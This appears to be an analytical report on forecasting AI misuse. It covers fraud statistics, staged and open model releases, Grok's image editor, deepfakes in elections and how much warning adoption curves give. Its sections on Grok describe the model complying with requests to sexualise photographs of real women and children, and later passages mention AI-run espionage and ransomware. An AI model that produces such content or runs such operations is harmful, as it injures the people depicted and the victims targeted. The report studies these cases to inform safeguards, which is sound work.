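The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. This is mostly because investment fraud, which causes very large losses, is more common among AI-related complaints. Without investment fraud, the averages are $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 overall.

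The totals don't show an obvious turning point after ChatGPT's release. Reported losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. Even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase in 2025. The totals alone can't rule out that AI kept growth from slowing further.

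### Cloned voices and a faked video call

Voice cloning software uses recordings of a person to produce new speech in their voice. Audio was the most common format in the impersonation cases that Marchal and colleagues found, ahead of video. The most common purposes were fraud and influencing opinion. In the best-known fraud, a finance worker transferred $25 million to scammers after a video call with AI imitations of several colleagues, including the chief financial officer.

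That one fraud cost almost as much as all the AI-related business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025, which came to $30 million from 135 complaints. An annual total this small could double or halve because of a single case, so next year's change shouldn't be treated as a trend.

Americans reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. The figure depends on whether victims believed the voice was cloned. A frightened person on a bad line may mistake a human actor for a clone, or never consider that the voice was fake.

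Reported dollar losses leave out some of the harm. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, sometimes with lip movements that don't match the sound. Reported losses from AI-related employment scams were nearly $13 million, but the applicants generally seem to want access to the employer's computer network, and the resulting losses may appear much later in another category.

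### ChatGPT's release as a turning point

Because victims may not notice that AI was used, *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) looks for a change in the total amount of crime when ChatGPT came out, rather than relying on what people said about AI. Its first dataset contains 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses from AbuseIPDB, a site where network administrators report attacks, between January 2022 and October 2023. The second contains 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from the site Chainabuse, between January 2021 and October 2023.

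They used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one straight line to the weeks before an event and another to the weeks after it:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂D + β₃A + error

Y is the number of reports in a week and T is the number of weeks since the data began. D is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 after, and A is the number of weeks since the release. β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without ChatGPT.

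| | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 a week | 529 a week |
| Earlier trend (β₁) | +14,110 each week | +4.2 each week |
| Jump at release (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in trend (β₃) | −16,670 each week | +10.2 each week |

The jumps are large, taking reports roughly 24% and 76% above the level the first line had reached. Counts in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, which can make a simple regression look more certain than it is. Luu and Samuel therefore repeated the analysis with a model that allows for this. Both jumps remained, though the plausible range for cryptocurrency scams widened to between 58 and 1,342 extra reports a week. Neither change in trend was distinguishable from zero any more, yet Luu and Samuel still describe a "sustained rise" in those scams.

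The second dataset also has a discrepancy. A regression like this should reproduce the total number of reports, but the published coefficients add up to only about 163,000 over the 145 weeks, so the regression may have left out much of the data.

A bigger difficulty is that the jump came too soon. Every adoption curve for AI-written text started near zero and took months to rise. For ChatGPT to cause an immediate 24% increase in malicious addresses worldwide, a great many attackers would have had to start using it within days, when most people had not yet tried it. Gradual adoption should make the trend steeper, but the trend in malicious addresses became slightly flatter, if it changed at all.

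Many other things could have caused a jump around 30 November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt 19 days earlier, which gave scammers many worried customers to target. Companies can set their security systems to report attacks to AbuseIPDB automatically, so one large new contributor could raise the count overnight, much as Amazon did with American reports of child abuse material. The AbuseIPDB data also include only one December, right after ChatGPT's release, so the regression can't separate ChatGPT's effect from an ordinary Christmas peak.

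A comparison group would help with most of this. Suppose that weekly phishing reports rose from 1,000 to 1,300 after ChatGPT's release, while reports of automated password-guessing, which gains little from a chatbot, rose from 1,000 to 1,240. ChatGPT probably didn't cause the increase of 240 that both share, so only the other 60 phishing reports might be due to it. Luu and Samuel mention that a comparison series would strengthen the analysis, but they don't use one. They could also have tested false release dates to see how often jumps of this size appear when nothing in particular has happened. They warn against reading the result as proof of cause, and without a comparison it is very weak evidence that AI increased crime.

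### How late each source comes

A company's monitor can flag abuse on the day it happens, but the public finds out much later. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity from as far back as December 2025, about nine months earlier. News stories about a single striking case can appear sooner, but gathering enough cases to compare takes much longer.

| Source | First results | Time since ChatGPT's release |
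|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's threat reports | Early 2024 | About 15 months |
| Marchal and colleagues' collection | After March 2024 | More than 15 months |
| Luu and Samuel's time series | 2025 | More than two years |
| FBI count of AI-related complaints | April 2026 | 40 months |

Companies could shorten the delay considerably by publishing monthly counts of active accounts and of accounts banned for each kind of abuse, and by saying when they changed their monitors. Even a rough ban rate for each kind of abuse would help forecasters more than another dozen remarkable cases.

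The FBI released its figures for 2025 on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so a fraud reported in January 2025 took 15 months to appear in the annual total. The bureau didn't record references to AI before 2025, so it has only one year of data on them. If the bureau keeps the same schedule, it will release the second year in spring 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release.

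## What staged and open releases revealed about early users

The release of a new AI tool can show within days who wants to use it, while official crime figures take years to come out. Each release works as a rough experiment because it changes who has access to a capability, and the date of the change is known. These experiments are uncontrolled, since companies choose the timing, the safeguards and often the users, and no two releases differ in only one respect.

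### GPT-2: a weaker model for everyone

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It had trained the model in four sizes and released them one at a time: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

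OpenAI first gave everyone a weaker model, whereas most staged deployments start by giving the full model to a few people. Abusers could try the weaker model from the first day, but anyone who found it useless had no reason to reveal what they would do with the full model.

OpenAI monitored public forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sorts potential abusers into three tiers: curious or ideological people with little skill, people who can program well enough to build, say, a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. Solaiman and colleagues found people in the two lower tiers discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone had carried it out. They thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The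 people involved showed little technical understanding.

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it reported some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone had written code to do this. Meanwhile, software developers had built tools for completing code and correcting grammar, and hobbyists had made poems, games and chatbots. So the first visible users were mostly programmers and hobbyists.

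Lack of capability explains only part of this. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that extremists could have done the same. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10. But Solaiman and colleagues found it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages without a person checking them, so a spammer with a working template had little to gain from the model.

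*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported fewer experiments with misuse since GPT-2's initial release and no successful deployments. It also found that talk of misuse rose and fell with media coverage, as talk of "dark AI" products seems to have done later. Professional threat analysts saw no change in the operations of the most skilled groups, though such groups rarely discuss their work publicly. There is therefore fairly good evidence that few amateurs were misusing GPT-2, but much weaker evidence about states and organised criminals.

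Some outsiders thought the caution was excessive. Oren Etzioni ran a research institute that had staged the release of its own model. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Solaiman and colleagues did make one good forecast. They warned that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse language models, as an app had done for face-swapping, but said the timing was hard to predict. Monitoring forums in 2019 could not have shown when such a product would appear.

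### GPT-3: preparing for propaganda, finding medical spam

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and, from June 2020, let selected developers and researchers use the model through its own servers. It could review their plans, limit how much text they generated and cut off their access. It could also observe how they used the model instead of relying on what people said in forums.

OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to sway public opinion. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) gives two examples that the company's risk assessments had emphasized less: spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

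The wrong forecast led OpenAI to cap the length of GPT-3's output, because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

OpenAI didn't say how many users the "hundreds" were drawn from, or how many of them were spammers. Influence operations may not have been rare, since a careful propagandist is much harder to spot than someone advertising miracle cures. But the cases do show that the company's list of expected abuses was incomplete, which it discovered only by giving people access.

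The approval process also screened developers more closely than their customers, such as the AI Dungeon players who wrote abusive stories. A provider can approve a business while knowing little about the thousands of people that business will serve.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Two image generators released four months apart in 2022 offer the closest thing to a comparison of closed and open access. Both could turn a short description into a fairly realistic picture.

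OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 to a limited number of people it trusted. It had removed sexual and violent images from the training data, and it blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities. By mid-May, users had made over 3 million images. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. That is at most about 1.5 confirmed violations per 10,000 downloaded or shared images.

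This rate is extremely low, but it describes people OpenAI had chosen and asked not to share realistic images of faces. It also leaves out violations that the automatic system missed.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with open weights. It came with a licence and a filter for sexual images, but users could switch the filter off by editing the code. The model was trained on web images that included pornography and some child abuse material. Kamachee and colleagues report that communities devoted to making non-consensual sexual images formed within months. They know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make such images of particular people at scale.

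The difference can't be attributed to open access alone, because the models also differed in their training data and in the tools developed for them. Open weights made such tools possible, but people still had to invent them. At first, most abusive images made with Stable Diffusion were of celebrities, whose faces the model could already generate. DreamBooth, a technique released that September, let users train the model to generate a new face from three to five photographs, which put private individuals at risk too.

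Stability AI's next release, Stable Diffusion 2.0, helps separate the effect of openness from that of training data. It came out in November 2022, also with open weights, but the company had filtered adult images out of the training data. Its successor, SDXL, appears to have included them again. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each generation on Civitai. The last column here follows from their counts and ratios.

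| Generation | Variants tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other variants | Other variants (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

Sexual variants fell about 200-fold from the first generation to the second, but other variants also fell about 80-fold. Most of the fall happened because people avoided the second generation for every purpose. Users complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists' styles as well as nudity, and they could keep using the first. The ratio of sexual to other variants, which fell from 0.49 to 0.20, is a better guide to how filtering changed the mix of uses. That is still a substantial effect, though nobody knows how hard people would have worked to undo the filtering if no unfiltered model had been available.

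The objection about training data is largely right. An open model built on filtered data attracted little sexual use, while Grok, a closed service, later produced abuse on an enormous scale.

| | Strong safeguards against sexual images | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | DALL-E 2: very few known violations | Grok, early January 2026: millions of sexualised images |
| Open weights | Stable Diffusion 2.x: few sexual variants | Stable Diffusion 1.x: widespread abuse |

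These four cases suggest that safeguards affect the amount of sexual misuse at least as much as openness does, though they can't settle the matter because they come from different years and involve very different audiences. Openness matters more for whether a company can limit misuse once it has begun. X was able to restrict Grok within days, while Stability AI could not take back its first model.

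### Grok: misuse by ordinary users

Before Grok, someone who wanted a fake nude of a real person usually had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture privately and post it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that X reduced these steps to one. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

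X introduced an image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, although The Quint found that Grok had already fulfilled a request of this kind on 17 December. Adult content creators seem to have started the trend by asking for sexualised versions of their own photographs as advertising, which isn't abuse. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* reports, citing the detection company Copyleaks, that other users almost immediately began doing the same to photographs of women who had not consented.

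Interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December, when X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold rise (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

Estimates of how many were sexualised depend on the definition and the days covered.

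| Who estimated | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000, from 1–7 January | At least 41% showed sexualised women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised, or just over 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | One 24-hour period in early January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |

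The third and fourth rows come from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The newspaper's total averages about 8,300 images an hour, which is higher than the "peak" of 7,751 that other researchers gave, so the counts must use different definitions or cover different days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include a harmless beach picture. None of the four estimates separates out images that the people shown had asked for.

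The newspaper's figure of 1.8 million is the safest to use, because its reporters meant it to be conservative and checked some of the results by hand. Even this figure is about 42 times the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, had at its peak in 2023, although a video takes more work than a still image. The campaign group's estimate of 23,000 images of children is based on 101 pictures in its sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

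X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and on 14 January it announced a block on putting real people into revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't apply to Grok's own app or website.

The best evidence on who was responsible comes from after these changes. Fontana and colleagues sampled public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. In 50,041 of them, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or about 3% of the 50,041, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

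The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone in the sample who asked Grok for an image. Four in five of those users appeared only once, but the 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine of them for 20%. The true share of repeat users is probably higher, since a sample of conversations would have missed many of each person's other requests.

Roughly one in 24 image-makers is far too many to be a small group of early specialists, and the requests needed no skill. Some of these people may have used "nudify" apps before, but the data can't show this. Most were paying subscribers by then, so they may differ from the much larger group in January. The evidence still fits a large number of casual abusers and a small, very active core. Banning the core might have prevented half of the cases in the sample, but most of the people responsible would have remained.

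The restrictions probably helped a great deal. Fontana and colleagues can't measure the change because they have no sample from before the restrictions, and their definition is stricter than the others. But differences in definition alone seem unlikely to explain a fall from at least 41% to 3%.

Governments took much longer to act. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January, and the European Commission opened one soon after. The British regulator, Ofcom, was still publishing updates on its case in mid-October (Ofcom, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) says the European Union's ban on nudification tools took effect only this week, and questions whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce those it has. The ban took 11 months, compared with about ten days for X's first limit.

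### Mythos Preview and the adaptation buffer

Anthropic did nearly the opposite with a model it thought dangerous for a different reason. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

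Outsiders learned something about the model's abilities in those two months. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

The restricted phase could show very little about abusers, because the participants were there to fix software. Watching a bank's security team will not show what a thief would try first, or how many thieves would try at all. The programme makes more sense as a way to gain time.

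Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that once one company reaches a capability, others reach it more and more cheaply, so trying to stop its spread for good is likely to fail. She wants governments and companies to use the buffer to strengthen their defences.

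Earlier releases suggest roughly how long others take to match a restricted model. By August 2019, six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. Stable Diffusion followed DALL-E 2 by four months. Open-weight models currently lag the leading closed models by several months. If that means four to eight, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and December 2026.

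That may be too early for exploiting software flaws in particular. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open-weight developers stay as far behind the trend as before, the buffer would be 11 to 15 months, ending between March and July 2027. The shorter estimate is safer for planning, because competitors tend to move faster once they know something is possible. For anyone able to get around Fable 5's safeguards, the buffer lasted only two months, until June.

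The months gained from a staged release help only people who know about the capability and can act on it. A software company can use them to patch a flaw before attackers find it, but a woman with photographs online can't take any comparable step, and the institutions that might protect her are slow. If X had first tested Grok's editing feature privately for four months, the European ban would still have come seven months too late.

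### Whom a trusted group leaves out

Staged deployment is supposed to give developers time and information, but starting with trusted users is much better for gaining time than for learning about misuse. Companies choose these users because they are unlikely to cause harm, so they are a poor sample of the people who will. An open release also attracts abusers, but by then the developer has lost control of the model and can no longer act on what it learns about them.

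At most 0.015% of the images downloaded or shared during DALL-E 2's preview were confirmed violations, while about 3% of Grok's image conversations produced abuse, a rate roughly 200 times as high. The two figures measure different things, and DALL-E 2 had far stronger safeguards, so the selection of early users explains an unknown part of the difference. Still, a forecast based on the preview's rate would have greatly underestimated abuse by the general public using a less guarded tool.

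Companies usually try to anticipate misuse with red teams, people they ask to attack a model before its release. Red teams are good at finding out what a model can be made to do, but less useful for predicting what people will want from it. Experiments showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda, for example, but no one seemed to be trying to use it that way. A red team would surely have found that GPT-3 could advertise fake medicines if anyone had thought to ask, but it was hard to know beforehand that this use would matter.

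For open-weight models, a red team also has to fine-tune the model as an abuser would, because prompting alone doesn't show what the model could do after further training. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of such fine-tuning tests in the technical reports for ten popular families of video models.

### Random groups and slower widening

A company could instead give early access to a small random sample of its ordinary users. If a fraction *a* of all users would abuse the tool, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes at least one abuser is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

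| Share who would abuse the tool | Chance that 1,000 random users include one | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (as in the Grok sample) | Almost certain | 70 |
| 0.1% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10% | About 30,000 |
| 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) | 0.01% | About 30 million |

A random trial would have worked very well for something like Grok's editing feature. A thousand randomly chosen image-makers would have included about 42 abusers, and a company that looked at their requests would have noticed the abuse. It would probably have underestimated the volume, though, because a group of 1,000 would have had only a 36% chance of including anyone like the nine heaviest users in Fontana and colleagues' sample. A random trial would almost certainly miss someone planning a crime that one person in ten million would attempt, such as a serious biological attack, so red teams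 are the better tool for those risks.

DALL-E 2's second phase came fairly close to this design. In May 2022 Jang announced that OpenAI would add up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. People who join a waiting list are keener than average and may behave better to keep their place, but they resemble the public much more than a hand-picked group does. At that rate, reaching a million users would have taken 19 years, so OpenAI planned to add people faster as it gained confidence.

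Random groups have two problems that a larger sample won't solve. The first is that some of the abuse they reveal will have real victims. A company can reduce this harm by refusing abusive requests and counting the attempts, or by keeping the group's pictures off the public site, but users whose requests are refused may give up or learn to disguise what they want. The second is that users imitate each other, and a random group separates them from the people they would imitate. The January surge on X followed a celebrity's post, and users could see what others were getting away with. In Bass's adoption model, a thousand scattered strangers would reveal something about p, the tendency to adopt independently, but almost nothing about q, the tendency to imitate others. Inviting whole groups of friends or followers would reveal more about q.

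Close monitoring each time a company widens access can catch some of the misuse that a small group doesn't reveal. In OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs recommended rate limits, approval of applications and checks for unusual activity, which also let a company see who is doing what. For this data to help with forecasting, the company would have to record abuse attempts per 1,000 users separately for each new group. If the tenth group attempts abuse at five times the rate of the first, the first group was unrepresentative, and the next one may be worse. A single rate for all users would hide this, because the many well-behaved early users would pull it down. The company also needs to decide beforehand what rate would make it stop widening access, since pausing gets harder once customers are waiting.

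Developers can do much of this before publishing a model's weights. Kamachee and colleagues suggest beta tests and a hosted service for fine-tuning, where developers can see what people try to teach the model while they can still change it. None of the ten video model families had documented a staged release. Competition is probably part of the reason. If rivals are about four months behind, as Stability AI was in 2022, a three-month trial would use up most of a developer's lead.

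## How well adoption curves would have warned of harm

X first limited Grok's image editor about ten days after people began misusing it, and Stability AI could not limit Stable Diffusion once it had published the weights. An earlier warning would have been useful to both companies, and records of early uptake might have provided one. One way to check is to review what a forecaster could have known at each point about the main generative capabilities since 2017.

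### Lead times for six capabilities

The table dates each measurement from its publication, since unpublished data can't warn the public. It counts harm as being at scale once someone had documented more than a thousand abusive items or victims, a low and somewhat arbitrary threshold.

| Capability | Public release | First visible illicit use | First usable measurement | First evidence of harm at scale | Lead time |
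|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap video | Late 2017 | November 2017 | January 2018 (forum membership) | October 2019 (14,678 videos) | 20 months |
| Image generation | August 2022 (open weights) | Within months | Late 2023 (visits to "nudify" sites) | Late 2023 (images on one forum) | None |
| AI-written text | June 2020 (GPT-3), November 2022 (ChatGPT) | By March 2022 (medical spam) | 2025 (AI share of malicious email) | Gap | Unknown |
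| Voice cloning | No clear date | August 2019 (one fraud) | April 2026 (FBI losses) | Gap | Unknown |
| Video generation | 2023–2025, in steps | First half of 2024 | Mid-2025 (1,286 abuse videos) | Mid-2025 (the same count) | None |
| Coding agents | 2025 | June 2025 (experiments) | 2026 (forum studies) | Gap (single cases only) | Unknown |

Face-swap video is the only case with a positive lead time, and 20 months overstates it. The adoption measure was the membership of a Reddit forum, which counted an audience. The data ended about two weeks after the membership figure, when Reddit closed the forum. Deeptrace found 7,964 deepfake videos in December 2018, so the harm was at scale within 11 months of that figure.

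For image generators, the first published measurements were already measurements of harm. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that in one month of 2023 the IWF counted more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated explicit pictures on one dark-web forum, though only some of them broke British law. Better data had been available for almost a year, since anyone could have started counting celebrity models on Civitai when the first one appeared in November 2022. Hawkins and colleagues published their count of those models in May 2025.

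Video generation followed the same pattern. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* links the 2025 jump to a much wider choice of open-source video models that year.

Voice cloning has the longest gap. *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket* (Croft, 2019) describes a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive and obtained $243,000. Deeptrace cautioned at the time that nobody had produced concrete evidence that the audio in such cases was synthetic. The FBI's first figure for "distress" scams with cloned voices came 80 months later, and it is too small and too dependent on victims' guesses to establish large-scale harm.

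With coding agents, the useful warnings came from companies' own investigations. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), OpenAI reported in June 2025 that attackers were starting to research automated hacking with language models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) dates Anthropic's report of the first known espionage campaign run largely by AI to 13 November 2025. JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model, followed in July 2026. OpenAI's report thus gave a decent thirteen months' warning of the first case without an adoption curve, though a single operation is not harm at scale.

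If Grok's image editor were added as a seventh row, its four dates would all fall within about two weeks, leaving little time for adoption data to warn of harm. The closest thing to an advance measurement was misleading, because only weeks earlier Kamachee and colleagues had found Grok's video tool less prominent in sexual forums than elsewhere.

### Cases chosen with hindsight

Even this poor record probably overstates how well adoption curves warn of harm, because the six capabilities are ones that people already associate with harm. A forecaster has to assess every new tool, including those that people later forget.

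Suppose that eight of 40 new capabilities later cause serious harm. Early illicit uptake raises an alarm for six of those eight, and also for 16 of the 32 harmless ones. Someone who reviewed only the harmful cases would find that the alarm worked 75% of the time, but just six of the 22 alarms, or 27%, would have been correct.

False alarms are easy to find. Forum members discussed misusing GPT-2 in 2019, and thousands of people signed up for WormGPT, yet neither is known to have caused large-scale harm. A fair test of adoption curves would need a list of capabilities drawn up before anyone knew which ones would cause harm.

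### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

An early curve also gives very little idea of how much misuse is coming. Suppose that 0.5% of the people in each of two populations are misusing a tool. The number roughly doubles each period at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling, which is 10% in one population and 60% in the other. The logistic curve, a standard S-shaped model of growth towards a limit, gives the share after t periods:

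F(t) = K / (1 + (K/s − 1) × 2^(−t))

Here K is the ceiling and s is the starting share.

| Periods | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| 6 | 7.7% | 21.0% |
| 8 | 9.3% | 41.0% |

After two periods, the curves are about 0.2 percentage points apart. A survey of 10,000 people would have a margin of error of about 0.26 points at that level, so it couldn't reliably distinguish a minor problem from one that will involve most of the population. Most measurements of illicit use are far less precise.

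The ceiling becomes easier to estimate once growth slows, but on a logistic curve the number of new users per period keeps rising until adoption reaches half the ceiling. In the first population that happens after a little over four periods, when half of the eventual abusers have already started.

A slowdown in adoption can also make demand look closer to its limit than it is. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that ten leading "nudify" sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier. Two months later, Grok's users made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Traffic to the sites had measured how many people would seek out a dedicated service, while Grok offered the same capability to people who were already on X.

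In longer comparisons, the problem is that the counts can cover different numbers of sites. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies online harm, found 181 sites with over 40 million unique visitors a month. Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. The total rose by two-thirds, but the average per site fell from about 700,000 to 220,000, so much of the increase may come from counting more sites.

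### Political deepfakes: the forecasts and the elections

Elections are the best test of forecasts about AI misuse, because people made public predictions and the elections then took place on known dates.

Chesney and Citron's law review article *Deep Fakes* became the leading early legal warning about deepfakes and democracy. One of its examples was a faked image of the gun-control campaigner Emma González tearing up the US Constitution. The image went viral, but several things limited the harm, including the existence of the genuine image. In June 2018, the Yale researcher Rebecca Crootof bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year. According to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018), she would win only if the video got more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. No known video met those terms.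 A notorious clip that autumn made the journalist Jim Acosta look aggressive by speeding up his arm movements, but InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* notes that its makers hadn't used AI.

Unlike most of the other forecasts, Crootof's bet could clearly be proved wrong, which is one mark of a good forecast. According to Croft, a 2019 article for the Carnegie Endowment called it "only a matter of time" before "maliciously manipulated or fabricated content" about a major candidate surfaced in 2020. An ordinary misleading edit would have made that true. The article also described a more specific scenario, in which a deepfake posted the night before the vote tipped the result, but this didn't happen.

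Traders on a play-money prediction market, *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, at one point put the chance of one in the 2024 US presidential campaign at 26%. To count, a deepfake had to reach at least 100,000 voters and still fool many people after journalists had debunked it. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The traders would score 0.07 if the answer was no and 0.55 if it was yes, while a constant guess of 50% always scores 0.25. But people could disagree about what "many" means, and one question isn't enough to tell whether the traders had any skill.

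Few forecasts of AI misuse have been scored, and a bet for a cocktail and a play-money market are weak evidence of anyone's accuracy. Sarma and colleagues found a similar lack of resolved forecasts about artificial general intelligence.

The 2024 elections are better documented. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database kept by Wired. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to read out typed messages. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or false captions, were seven times as common as AI-generated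 content.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI wouldn't cause a wave of political misinformation, so they were partly evaluating their own forecast, and a database of 78 cases for the whole world surely missed many. Their explanation is still persuasive. Making false content was never the difficult part, and AI doesn't make it much easier to get people to see or believe it. Wack, Walker and colleagues also found that deceptive items were only a fraction of political deepfakes (*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, 2025).

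The most famous American case was a phone call in January 2024 in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. The low cost and early example did not start a trend, and PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* points out that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have deterred imitators.

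Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that spending on such ads in the 2026 midterm elections was over 3,000 times the 2024 level. That multiple implies a 2024 total of about $62,000 or less, so it is large partly because the base is small, as with the IWF's percentages, but $187 million is still a large sum. An adoption curve that ended in 2024 would have given no warning of spending on that scale.

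In 2018, people expected ads like these to come from an anonymous saboteur or a foreign state. But the National Republican Senatorial Committee openly released a video in which an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, read out his own old social media posts. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in a corner, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Fortune reported that more than 70% of the 220 videos the Wesleyan Media Project had found by October didn't disclose the use of AI.

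It isn't clear whether these ads changed any results. Representative Thomas Massey lost a primary by ten points after opponents ran a deepfake ad against him, but a reporter in The Washington Times (2026) called a direct link between the ad and his loss "quite debatable". It was also the most expensive House race ever for advertising, so voters saw plenty of other messages. The forecasters of 2018 and 2019 correctly predicted that campaigns would use deepfakes to mislead voters, but their timing was off by at least six years. Nobody has shown that deepfakes changed election results, which was the effect that worried them most.

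### What early users did reveal

In 2019, Vice contrasted the panic about elections with Deeptrace's finding that nearly all deepfakes were pornographic. A forecaster who assumed that people would keep using deepfakes in the same way would have been right for the next six years. This is the best argument for studying early adopters, whose behaviour predicts the direction of misuse better than a list of things the technology could do.

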